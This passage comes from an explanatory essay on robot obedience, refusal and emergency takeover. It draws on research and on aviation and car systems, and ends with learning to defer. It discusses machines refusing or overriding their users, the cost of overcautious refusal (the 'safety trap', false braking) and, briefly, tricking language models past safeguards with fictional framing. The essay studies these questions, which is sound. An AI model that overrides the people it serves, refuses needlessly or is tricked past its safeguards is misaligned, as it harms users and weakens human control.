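Milli and colleagues also studied what happens when the robot's model is wrong. Suppose a self-driving taxi's software assumes that passengers care only about speed and price. A passenger asks for the coast road, which is slower and more expensive, because she likes the view. No weighting of speed and price would make the coast road the best choice, so the taxi treats her request as a mistake. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked features that the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed.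 Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than those that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

A robot can also test whether its model is missing something. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it estimated the human's preferences from that order alone and checked whether the estimate would have led it to choose the same action. A robot that estimates by maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that make the order most probable, should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something that matters to the human, and it should keep obeying. Robots whose models lacked features did better with this check than without it, and the others did just as well. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots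 should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

### Refusing with empathy or with an alternative

People also have to accept a robot's refusal, or they may lose trust in the robot or stop using it. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulated environment to measure safety and trust together. A robot receives commands of uncertain risk from a simulated partner, whose trust and mood change with the robot's behaviour. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose a safer alternative, or refuse. It can refuse plainly, with a reason, with a reason and empathy, or with a reason and an alternative.

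Kuzmenko and Shvai first tried simple rules. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70% of the risky commands, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 26%. They then trained four robots by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. All four caused harm on less than 2% of the risky commands when working with the kinds of partner they had trained with.

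The robots did less well in stress tests, which combined unfamiliar kinds of partner with changes such as noisier risk estimates. The rate of harm rose to between 8% and 11%, and average trust fell from above 0.9 to around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robots also refused more often, about 26 to 31 times per run instead of 14 to 17. The safest of the four robots was blocked from complying when the risk seemed high. It still caused harm on 1.3% of risky commands in familiar conditions and 8.3% in the stress tests, although Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their summary that such blocks eliminate unsafe compliance.

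The options besides obeying or refusing mattered most. When Kuzmenko and Shvai stopped one of the robots from asking for clarification or offering alternatives, its rate of harm in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Its F1 score, which is high only if a robot both refuses and complies when it should, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

The researchers also tested how people judge refusals. They asked 54 volunteers, mostly young people in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, such as lifting a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, volunteers were randomly assigned a version in which the robot complied, refused with empathy, or refused and offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly to move the crate. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 for compliance, 6.11 for the empathic refusal and 6.20 for the refusal with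 an alternative. Volunteers rated the refusal with an alternative safest and the empathic refusal most empathetic.

The study shows that these readers preferred a robot that refused a dangerous order to one that obeyed it. It shows less about the effect of empathy and alternatives, because nobody read a plain refusal for comparison. Every order was clearly risky, so every refusal was justified. People may react quite differently to a robot that refuses a sensible request. Volunteers also rated how much blame the robot would deserve if something went wrong. Kuzmenko and Shvai used these ratings to build a model of blame but do not report the averages, so it is unclear whether people blame a robot less for refusing. The trust scores in the simulation are not independent evidence, because Kuzmenko and Shvai set the partner's reactions partly from the same ratings.

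Briggs and colleagues tested how people judge a robot's wording when it objects to misdeeds of varying seriousness. Fifty-eight people watched videos of a robot teaching two players the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot for a hint or asked it to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot replied with a polite question, such as whether the player was sure he should be asking, or with a rebuke that the request was wrong. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request, and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the polite question too mild for the wallet request.

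Briggs and colleagues also cite evidence that a robot should be careful about asking for clarification when a request is plainly immoral, because the question may be a bad influence on the requester and bystanders. This qualifies the benchmark's result. Asking is useful when the robot is unsure whether an action is dangerous, but it is a poor response to someone who asks the robot to search a wallet.

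### When doing nothing also harms

The guide dog's refusal is easy to defend because staying on the pavement is safe. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) builds this safe option into a mathematical model. A leader proposes an action, and a follower obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes. The leader can recognize an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which actions are harmful. The follower earns a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking any other.

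Hornig and Mirsky show that two players who choose optimally will reach the goal if a safe route to it exists, even though the follower earns nothing for getting there. If no such route exists, the players are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the follower keeps blocking harmful actions and collecting points, and the leader never arrives. For example, if a handler is on a traffic island with constant traffic on both sides, her guide robot is right to refuse each time she tells it to cross, but she never gets off the island.

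In the model, the handler on the island can wait forever without coming to harm, because nothing changes while she waits. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real surroundings change. If she is having an asthma attack, each refusal uses up time she may not have.

Slavkovik and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a passenger who urgently needs to get to hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi refuses and continues on its route. Although this is a refusal rather than a takeover, it may harm the passenger just as badly, and the taxi has still decided how long she must wait for a doctor.

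When a machine is already moving, it can be hard to say what counts as doing nothing. Mirsky and Stone give the example of a powered wheelchair that brakes while crossing a congested road, although its user keeps pressing the accelerator. If the chair had stayed on the pavement when she told it to cross, it would have refused an order. Braking on the road is a takeover, because it blocks what she is already doing, and it may leave her sitting in traffic. The chair has no neutral option there, since it must either keep moving as she ordered or stop against her wishes.

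The distinction between refusal and takeover is still useful because a robot that can only refuse has fewer ways to do damage. But the safety of refusing depends on whether the situation stays tolerable while nobody acts, and on whether the human has another way to get the task done. In the numerical example above, the robot with a good model gained 1.1 per order when refusing was worth 0. If every refusal is worth −6 instead, the robot gains 4 for each of the 15 harmful orders it refuses and loses 16 for each of the 4 good ones. Its advantage falls to −0.04, so it would do slightly better to obey every time.

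One remedy is to let the human insist. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that this should depend on the robot's reason for refusing:

| Reason for the refusal | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
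| The machine has more efficient things to do | In an emergency |

Under this scheme, the passenger can force the U-turn even if it is illegal, as long as it doesn't endanger anyone else. The user must show that she has the authority to override the machine and must accept liability. If the machine objects on moral or legal grounds, she must also discuss the objection with it first.

Slavkovik and colleagues say that the blind owner at the crossing should not be able to order her guide robot forward, which seems to conflict with their argument that users should be able to override refusals made for their own safety. The two positions can be reconciled if users must know the risk before they can override a refusal. A surgeon who knows what might happen could then insist on a risky technique, but a blind owner who has not heard the car could not order the robot to cross.

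The other difficulty concerns immoral orders. One of their ten cases is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. According to the table, its user could override the refusal by taking responsibility. But they don't let users override a refusal based on danger to bystanders, because bystanders have not consented to that danger. The people who would receive the emails have not consented either. It would be more consistent to let users override a refusal only when it protects nobody but the user.

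### Tricks and wrong refusals

People can deceive a robot that weighs reasons by giving it false ones. The Nao at the edge dropped its objection when a person promised to catch it, but that promise could have been a lie. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* describes how people get language models to help with harmful requests by presenting the requests as fiction. Mirsky warns that people could exploit a machine's capacity to disobey and get it to set aside its own safeguards, and calls for a second layer of protection against this. In an article for The Conversation, Scheutz imagines a child who pretends to play catch with a robot in front of an open window and then ducks.

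These tricks can talk a robot out of a justified refusal, but they are a poor argument for obedience because an obedient robot would not have refused in the first place. The child could get an obedient robot to throw the ball out of the window just by asking.

The ability to refuse creates a new danger, because someone could trick a robot into refusing a proper order, for example by telling a hospital's delivery robot that the corridor to the operating theatre is unsafe. Designers can reduce this risk by having the robot check such claims with its own sensors and give more weight to people whose role it can confirm. They could also have the Nao check the promise to catch it by looking for a pair of hands before it walks.

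Robots will also refuse orders wrongly without anyone tricking them. Slavkovik and colleagues accept this, which is one reason they want a machine to justify every refusal. If a robot says there is no support ahead, a person who can see solid floor knows at once that its sensor has failed. A blind handler whose robot reports an approaching car cannot check so easily, and has to rely on how often the robot has been right before.

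People may also give in to a refusal that has little reasoning behind it. In another experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans, and it protested when they chose a red tower that it had apparently just built. It would have obeyed after a few more requests. Of the participants who came back to the red tower after an earlier protest, between a third and a half stopped before the robot gave in. Briggs and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a robot could dissuade people from doing wrong. But a hidden operator controlled the robot, which did no moral reasoning, and people might give in just as readily when a robot's objection is mistaken.

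How cautious a robot should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong refusal causes a delay and obeying a harmful order is 100 times as bad, the robot should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%, even though most of its refusals may then be unnecessary. A guide robot at a busy road is in roughly this position. If the two errors are equally bad, a robot should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. For everyday requests, where a mistake does little damage and the person usually knows what she wants, Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards obedience is sound.

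## The view that a robot may take over in an emergency

If a driver hasn't noticed that the car ahead is slowing sharply, her car can't help by refusing an order, because she hasn't given one. Inagaki and Sheridan used their probability model to compare warning the driver with braking for her. They concluded that a machine must sometimes take control on its own initiative, even when its designers want a human in command.

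The argument for letting a robot take over starts from the fact that people do not always heed warnings, and those who do need time to understand them and act. If a machine always chose the right action, it would plainly be better for it to act than to warn, but real machines make mistakes too.

### Missing actions and harmful actions

Inagaki and Sheridan model missing actions, such as a failure to brake, separately from harmful ones, such as moving into an occupied lane. For a missing action, the computer monitors the road first. If the situation appears unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking and responds if she is not. For a harmful action, the computer reverses the order, first looking for signs that the driver is about to change lanes and then checking whether the lane is clear.

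In the model, U means that the situation really is unsafe and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is taking the action in question and NA that she is not. Quotation marks show what the computer concludes, so P(“U”|U) is the probability that it recognizes a real danger, and P(“U”|S) is the probability of a false alarm. If the driver is not braking for a real danger, the chance of preventing an accident is:

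With a warning: P(“U”|U) × P(“NA”|NA) × P(IA|warning)

With automatic braking: P(“U”|U) × P(“NA”|NA)

IA means that the driver initiates the action after the warning. That probability is at most 1, so braking for her can never prevent fewer accidents than warning her. If she is moving into an occupied lane, the chances are:

With a warning: P(“A”|A) × P(“U”|U) × P(BO|warning)

With soft protection: P(“A”|A) × P(“U”|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

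With hard protection: P(“A”|A) × P(“U”|U)

BO means she breaks off the lane change. Hard protection comes out best because it does not depend on her doing so.

The designer's choice of response affects how much harm false alarms do, but not how often they occur. Their probability is P(“U”|S) × P(“NA”|NA) in the braking case and P(“A”|A) × P(“U”|S) in the lane-change case. A false warning is annoying, while unnecessary braking may cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. When a lane change is safe, soft protection triggered by a false alarm makes it harder, and hard protection makes it impossible.

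Inagaki and Sheridan treat that last consequence as a lost opportunity, which is right for a driver who wants to overtake but understates the harm to a driver who is swerving around a child. Even if the next lane is occupied, hitting the car in it may be better than hitting the child. Their model can't represent this case because it classes every move into an occupied lane as an error.

The model also assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently. That is plausible for braking, where the car measures the pedal directly and is very unlikely to misread it. It is less plausible for lane changes, since darkness or heavy rain could hamper both a rear-facing camera and a driver trying to use her mirrors. The computer must also guess what she intends. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes how researchers inferred this from mirror glances, which become much more frequent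 about ten seconds before a lane change. But a driver may also look in her mirror without meaning to change lanes. If the car then applies its protection silently, she probably won't notice, because she isn't turning the wheel.

### How many false alarms are too many

An example with invented numbers illustrates these formulas. Suppose the computer recognizes a danger with probability 0.95 and recognizes with probability 0.98 that the driver is not braking. Suppose also that she responds in time to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%, of the accidents that her inaction would cause. A warning prevents 70% of that 93%, or 65% of the accidents.

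Now suppose that the computer gives a false alarm in one safe moment out of 1,000, and that only one moment in 100,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 moments in which the driver is not braking, the car brakes unnecessarily about 98 times (99,999 × 0.001 × 0.98) and prevents 0.93 accidents. That is about 105 unnecessary brakings for each accident prevented, even though the computer classifies 99.9% of safe moments correctly. If a moment lasts one second, the car brakes unnecessarily three or four times an hour.

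Such a system is better than none only if a false braking does, on average, less than 1/105 of the harm of an accident. The limit is stricter when the alternative is a warning. A warning would go off wrongly just as often, so replacing it with braking prevents 0.28 more accidents but turns 98 false warnings into 98 false brakings. This is worthwhile only if the extra harm from each false braking, compared with a false warning, is at most about 1/350 of the harm of an accident.

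The designer can get better results by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes. The second column below shows a hypothetical case in which a higher threshold misses more dangers but nearly eliminates false alarms.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers recognized | 95% | 80% |
| False alarms | 1 in 1,000 safe moments | 1 in 1,000,000 safe moments |
| Accidents prevented by a warning | 65% | 55% |
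| Accidents prevented by braking | 93% | 78% |
| Wrong brakings per accident prevented | 105 | 0.125, or one for every eight accidents |

Braking at the higher threshold still prevents more accidents than warning at the lower one. It therefore makes sense for a car to warn on weak evidence and brake only on strong evidence. The trade-off may be less favourable with real sensors, so a manufacturer has to measure it on the road.

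Timing matters for the same reason. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer can reduce false alarms by waiting to collect more information, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking doesn't have to allow time for the driver to react, so it can wait longer, until the car needs all the remaining distance to stop.

### What drivers accepted in the simulator

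*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) tested both kinds of takeover on ten students in a moving driving simulator. The students drove along a motorway at about 80 km/h while doing mental arithmetic aloud, which made them less attentive. In one scenario, a closure forced them to change lanes just as a faster car approached in their blind spot. In another, a fast car cut in ahead of them and braked hard.

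Everyone drove first without help. Half then drove with spoken warnings followed by machine action, and the other half did so in the opposite order. The machine action was hard protection in the lane-change scenario and automatic braking in the other. Each student met each danger twice under each condition, which gave these numbers of crashes:

| | No help | Warning | Machine action |
|---|---|---|---|
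| Changing into an occupied lane | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Car cutting in and braking | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

For lane changes, the students rated hard protection significantly less acceptable than the warning. For braking, they did not rate automatic action significantly less acceptable than a warning. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was preferable for lane changes and automatic action was preferable for braking.

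The crash counts don't fit Inagaki and Sheridan's later summary, in which hard protection prevented accidents better than a warning. Here, there were three crashes with hard protection and one with a warning, a difference too small to mean much. So the hard protection that the students were reluctant to accept may not have made them safer.

Surprise may explain part of it. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) reported in *Support by Warning or by Action* that participants accepted machine action as long as it could not take them by surprise. A driver who sees a car braking in front of her understands at once why her own car is braking, but if her wheel will not turn because of a car she has not seen, she may think the wheel is broken.

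Soft protection, here a slightly stiffer steering wheel, avoids this confrontation and did well in a later experiment. Itoh reports ten drives per condition in each of four lane-change situations. Of the 40 drives in each condition, 18 ended in a crash without help, 4 with a warning and 2 with the stiffer wheel. In the hardest situation, all ten drivers crashed without help, four with a warning and none with the stiffer wheel.

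Itoh suspects that the remaining crashes came from a misunderstanding. In some situations, the driver could see a second car in the mirror, but not the hidden one. A driver who thought the wheel had stiffened because of the visible car might have judged the gap wide enough and pushed through. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, likewise warn that a driver's wrong reasoning can undo soft protection. Itoh describes one remedy, a side mirror that turns to show the driver the hidden car so that she can take it into account when deciding whether to push through.

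In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, Inagaki (2008) sees no serious concerns about letting a machine act when a human cannot, but considers it controversial to let a machine stop a human from acting. But a machine can misjudge whether a human is able to act, and several systems now in use depend on that judgment.

### Takeover rules in use

The systems below all give a machine's decision priority in an emergency, but on different terms.

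| System | Trigger | Can the human overcome it? | When control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground collision avoidance in the F-16 | The predicted path hits the ground and the last chance to pull up has come | Yes, with an override | Once the aircraft is on a safe path |
| Collision-avoidance advisory in airliners | Another aircraft is roughly 15 to 35 seconds from its closest approach | Yes, but the rules tell pilots to follow the advisory | When the system announces that the conflict is over |
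| Envelope protection in Airbus airliners | The aircraft reaches a limit, such as 67 degrees of bank | Not with the sidestick while the system works normally | When the pilot's commands are back within the limits |
| Envelope protection in the Boeing 777 | The aircraft reaches a limit, such as 35 degrees of bank | Yes, with extra force | When the aircraft is back within the limits |
| Automatic emergency braking | A collision is imminent and the driver is not braking enough | Usually, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard | When the danger has passed or the car has stopped |
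| Emergency autoland | Someone presses a button, or the pilot stops responding | Yes, by disconnecting the autopilot | At once if the pilot disconnects it, otherwise after landing |

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine, describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity (8 g). His aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor called "recover" over the radio. The aircraft then automatically rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

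The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken control. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would hit the ground, the system prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level and puts the aircraft into a climb.

The system must first do no harm, second avoid interfering with the pilot, and only third prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards targets on purpose, so a system that pulled up whenever the ground was close would be useless to them, and they might switch it off. Its designers therefore made it wait until a crash is almost certain. Like the higher threshold in the invented example, this order of priorities allows some missed rescues to avoid many wrong ones.

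Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when pilots fly a controllable aircraft into the ground. The system can prevent 98% of such accidents, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system.

The system's record so far is good. Shapiro reports that in 2016 the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article about plans to install it on Israeli F-16s, quotes a Lockheed Martin executive who says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures but describes 2020 as the future, so the count may be out of date. The US Navy also plans to install the system, according to Aviation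 Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

There is less evidence about its errors. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in 560. Tests in which the aircraft is supposed to pull up also provide little evidence of how often it would pull up unnecessarily.

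The system also depends on other equipment. Taiwan's F-16s did not have it when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) quotes a former instructor who cautions against blaming its absence, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails. A month earlier, another Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. His wingman's radio calls woke him in time, but a warning cannot save an unconscious pilot if it doesn't wake him.

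Auto GCAS is the strongest practical case for takeover. An unconscious pilot is making no decision for the system to override, and almost no conscious pilot wants to hit the ground. A pilot who objects can override the system, and the system returns control within seconds.

### Two instructions above Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an advisory system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is near. The two units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

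According to the 2004 report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, a controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew briefly discussed the contradiction, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

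The BFU attributed the accident to more than the crew's actions. The controller was working two stations alone, and maintenance had disabled part of his equipment. International rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as a more important safeguard than TCAS. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict between TCAS instructions and a controller's.

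The International Civil Aviation Organization clarified in 2003 that a pilot must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

One reason for this rule is that TCAS has more recent information than the controller, whose radar picture updates every few seconds. Another is that the two aircraft must coordinate their maneuvers. Even a controller with perfect information might give one crew an instruction that conflicts with the one the other crew has just received from TCAS. The system works only if each crew can rely on the other to obey it, which they can't do if crews decide case by case whether to comply. A general right for the human to decide would therefore be dangerous here, even if every pilot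 had excellent judgment.

The rule still needs exceptions, so designers suppress climb and descend instructions close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal. When an American Airlines jet and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington in January 2025, the jet's crew had received a traffic alert but no instruction to climb or descend. Engineers also had to allow for pilots who disobey. A later version of TCAS checks whether both aircraft are responding properly and can reverse its instructions if one is not, which might have helped at Überlingen.

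### Limits that pilots cannot exceed

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether a pilot may fly an airliner beyond its normal limits. In most modern Airbus airliners, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick inputs and prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. This hard protection applies at least while the system is working normally. In the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near the limits, but a pilot can exceed the limits by applying more force.

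In 1985, a 747 dived near San Francisco, and its crew pulled about 5 g to recover, twice what an Airbus would have allowed. Supporters of Boeing's approach can cite this recovery, but supporters of Airbus can reply that Airbus's protection might have stopped the roll before the dive began. A limit is hard to judge by one accident, because the same limit might have prevented the emergency or blocked the recovery.

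The 2009 landing on the Hudson River, which all 155 people on board survived, also supports both sides. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that envelope protection let the captain of the Airbus pull the stick fully back without stalling, when he had no working engines and little time. But the flight-control software also reduced the effect of his final attempt to raise the nose, and the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have.

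Hard protection is most dangerous when its sensor data is wrong. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in its readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain reported that pulling back on his stick at first had no effect. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, as passengers and crew were thrown against the ceiling.

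The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) traced the dives to a flaw in the software meant to filter out such spikes. The filter failed only when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, and the Bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours. That is an excellent record judged by frequency alone, but on this flight a protection that no one on board could override had caused the emergency.

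Having several sensors helps, and the 737 MAX was redesigned on that principle after its accidents, but several sensors can fail in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position after take-off from Bilbao. The computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They had to keep pulling back until they switched off part of the air-data system, which disabled the automatic protection that was pushing the nose down.

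A hard limit should therefore come with a way to disable it that a crew can find under pressure. Soft protection has this built in because pilots can push through it, but they can also do so when they are mistaken.

### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking is the takeover that most people are likely to experience, and the pattern in Inagaki and Sheridan's model also appears on real roads. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2017) compared American cars with and without the technology. Cars that only warned their drivers hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without a warning, and cars that could also brake did so 50% less often. In 2025 PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, found that the technology prevented 46% of such crashes in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52% in cars from 2021 to 2023.

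Regulators were once much more hesitant. Itoh notes that in 2008 Japan prohibited automatic braking designed to avoid a crash. Inagaki (2011) explains in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that carmakers could offer automatic braking only to soften a collision, because officials feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car did everything for them.

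Inagaki doubted that this would happen with emergency brakes. A driver who relies on cruise control gains time to relax or look for a turning. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so relying on it gains her almost nothing, and if it fails she has no time to step in. The argument is persuasive for deliberate reliance, but a driver who reads messages at the wheel may not weigh the risks and benefits so carefully.

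Warnings can also make drivers dependent. In experiments that Itoh describes, some drivers who received early alarms began to wait for the alarm instead of braking when the situation looked dangerous. They braked significantly late when it failed to sound. Alarms timed to each driver's usual braking did not have this effect, but they prevented slightly fewer collisions. Japan's fear of reliance was therefore reasonable, but it was not a good reason to prefer warnings. The government later made automatic braking compulsory on new domestic car models from November 2021.

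The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a similar rule in 2024, requiring the technology in new cars from September 2029. It estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Under the United Nations regulation that many other countries use, the car must normally warn the driver before it brakes, and the driver must be able to interrupt the braking with an action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. This works much like soft protection for a driver who has seen the obstacle and has a better plan.

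Unwanted braking remains a problem. In 2024 the American agency escalated an investigation into almost three million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. The reports included dozens of crashes. A driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but this is of little use if the car behind already has no room to stop.

The American rule includes two tests for false alarms. The car must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked cars. These tests are sensible, but they can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. In the invented example, the intolerable system gave one false alarm in a thousand safe moments, while the good one gave one in a million. Only records from a very large amount of ordinary driving can show which kind of system a manufacturer has built.

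### Landing without the pilot

Emergency autoland replaces the pilot for the rest of the flight. Garmin's system, which American regulators first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine. It is meant for aircraft whose pilot may be the only person on board able to fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure.

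Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and autoland engaged automatically. They were conscious and could have disconnected it, but they let it land the aircraft because the situation was complicated and they did not know what else might fail. Meanwhile, the system automatically broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated.

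The system had therefore misjudged the pilots' condition, but no harm resulted. The pilots could have taken back control by pressing a button if they had wanted to land themselves. A low threshold for taking over makes sense when a conscious pilot can cancel a mistaken takeover this easily, because the mistake does little harm, while failing to take over when needed may kill everyone on board. The same threshold would be reckless if the system locked the pilots out until it had landed.

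## The view that whoever is more often right should decide

The pilots near Denver let autoland finish the flight because they judged that it was safer at that moment. Under a deferral rule, the same comparison is made for every decision, and each case goes to the party expected to decide it better. If a car judges gaps in traffic better than its driver at night but worse by day, the car should prevail at night and the driver by day.

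People who depend on a decision mostly want it to be right. A woman whose tumour is missed gains nothing from a doctor, rather than a program, having made the final decision. But letting whoever is more often right decide only works for questions with a correct answer, so it cannot settle a dispute over aims. It also requires someone to know beforehand which party is more likely to be right, which is much harder than it sounds.

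### How software learns to defer

Computer scientists call their version of the idea "learning to defer". They train software to classify cases and also to decide which cases to pass to a human. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the best possible rule when all mistakes are equally bad. Let x be what the software knows about a case, y the correct answer and h the human's answer. The software should pass the case on when:

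P(h = y | x) > max P(y | x)

The left side is the chance that the human is right about a case that looks like this one. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, given the information the software has.

Earlier software abstained when its confidence in an answer was low, regardless of who would take the case next. This can lead to more errors. A program with 60% confidence in its answer should keep the case if the human gets such cases right only 55% of the time, while a program with 95% confidence should pass the case on if the human is right 99% of the time.

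*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard training method, in which the software has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for deferring to the human. On each training example, the method raises the score of the correct answer. If the human got that example right, it also raises the score for deferring. Once trained, the software chooses the output with the highest score. To train it, developers need past cases with both the correct answers and the human's answers.

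Even when software makes the best possible use of its data, deferring to a human can improve decisions if the human has information the software lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has looked after a patient for years.

### An invented example

Suppose a clinic sorts scans into "healthy" and "ill". The doctor is right about 85% of scans, the software is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 scans, the average results are:

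| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 76.5 | 8.5 |
| Doctor wrong | 13.5 | 1.5 |

The doctor and the software disagree on 22 of every 100 scans, and the software is right on 13.5 of those, or 61%. The clinic gets 90% of scans right if the software wins every disagreement and 85% if the doctor does. Someone who could always tell which of them was right would get 98.5% right, because both are wrong on only 1.5 scans.

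The software's better overall record does not mean that it should win every time. Suppose 80 of the 100 scans are routine and 20 are unusual:

| | Doctor's accuracy | Software's accuracy | When they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | 85% | 95% | The software is right 77% of the time |
| Unusual scans | 85% | 70% | The doctor is right 71% of the time |

These figures are consistent with the overall rates of 85% and 90%. If the clinic leaves routine scans to the software and unusual ones to the doctor, it gets 93% right, which is better than either alone but well short of 98.5%.

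Much depends on the errors being independent. If the software erred only on scans that the doctor also got wrong, they would disagree about 5 scans in 100. The software would be right about all 5, so no way of choosing between them could do better than 90%. A human who makes all the same mistakes as a machine cannot improve its results by overriding it.

### When an override helps

In a task with two possible answers, a correct override removes an error and a mistaken one creates an error. If the doctor overrides the software in a share v of all cases and is right in a share q of those overrides, accuracy changes by:

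v × (2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is more than one half. If she overrides the software every time she disagrees, only 39% of her overrides are correct, and accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If she overrides it in only 11 cases out of 100 and is right in 60% of them, accuracy rises to 92.2%. The result therefore depends on how well she chooses when to override, which her overall accuracy does not measure.

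The threshold of one half no longer applies if there are more than two possible answers, because the human and the machine can disagree and both be wrong. An override then helps on average if the human is more likely than the machine to be right, even if her chance of being right is below one half.

Who should decide also depends on whether one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Changing the software's "healthy" to "ill" is then worthwhile if the doctor is right more than 10% of the time when she disagrees, while changing "ill" to "healthy" requires her to be right more than 90% of the time. A clinic might sensibly let any doctor add a patient to the list for further tests but require strong evidence to remove one.

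### Moving control during a task

A scan stays the same while people consider it, but the better party to control a moving vehicle may change within seconds, and each change of control has a downside. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model this problem in a framework called Flip-Team.

In Flip-Team, a human and a machine have the same goal, and only one of them is in control at a time. The human ranks higher, so the machine can take over from her only if she agrees. She can take over from the machine without its consent, but she may not do so if she is tired or trusts it too much. The model therefore includes her override propensity, p, the probability that she takes control when the machine has not asked her to.

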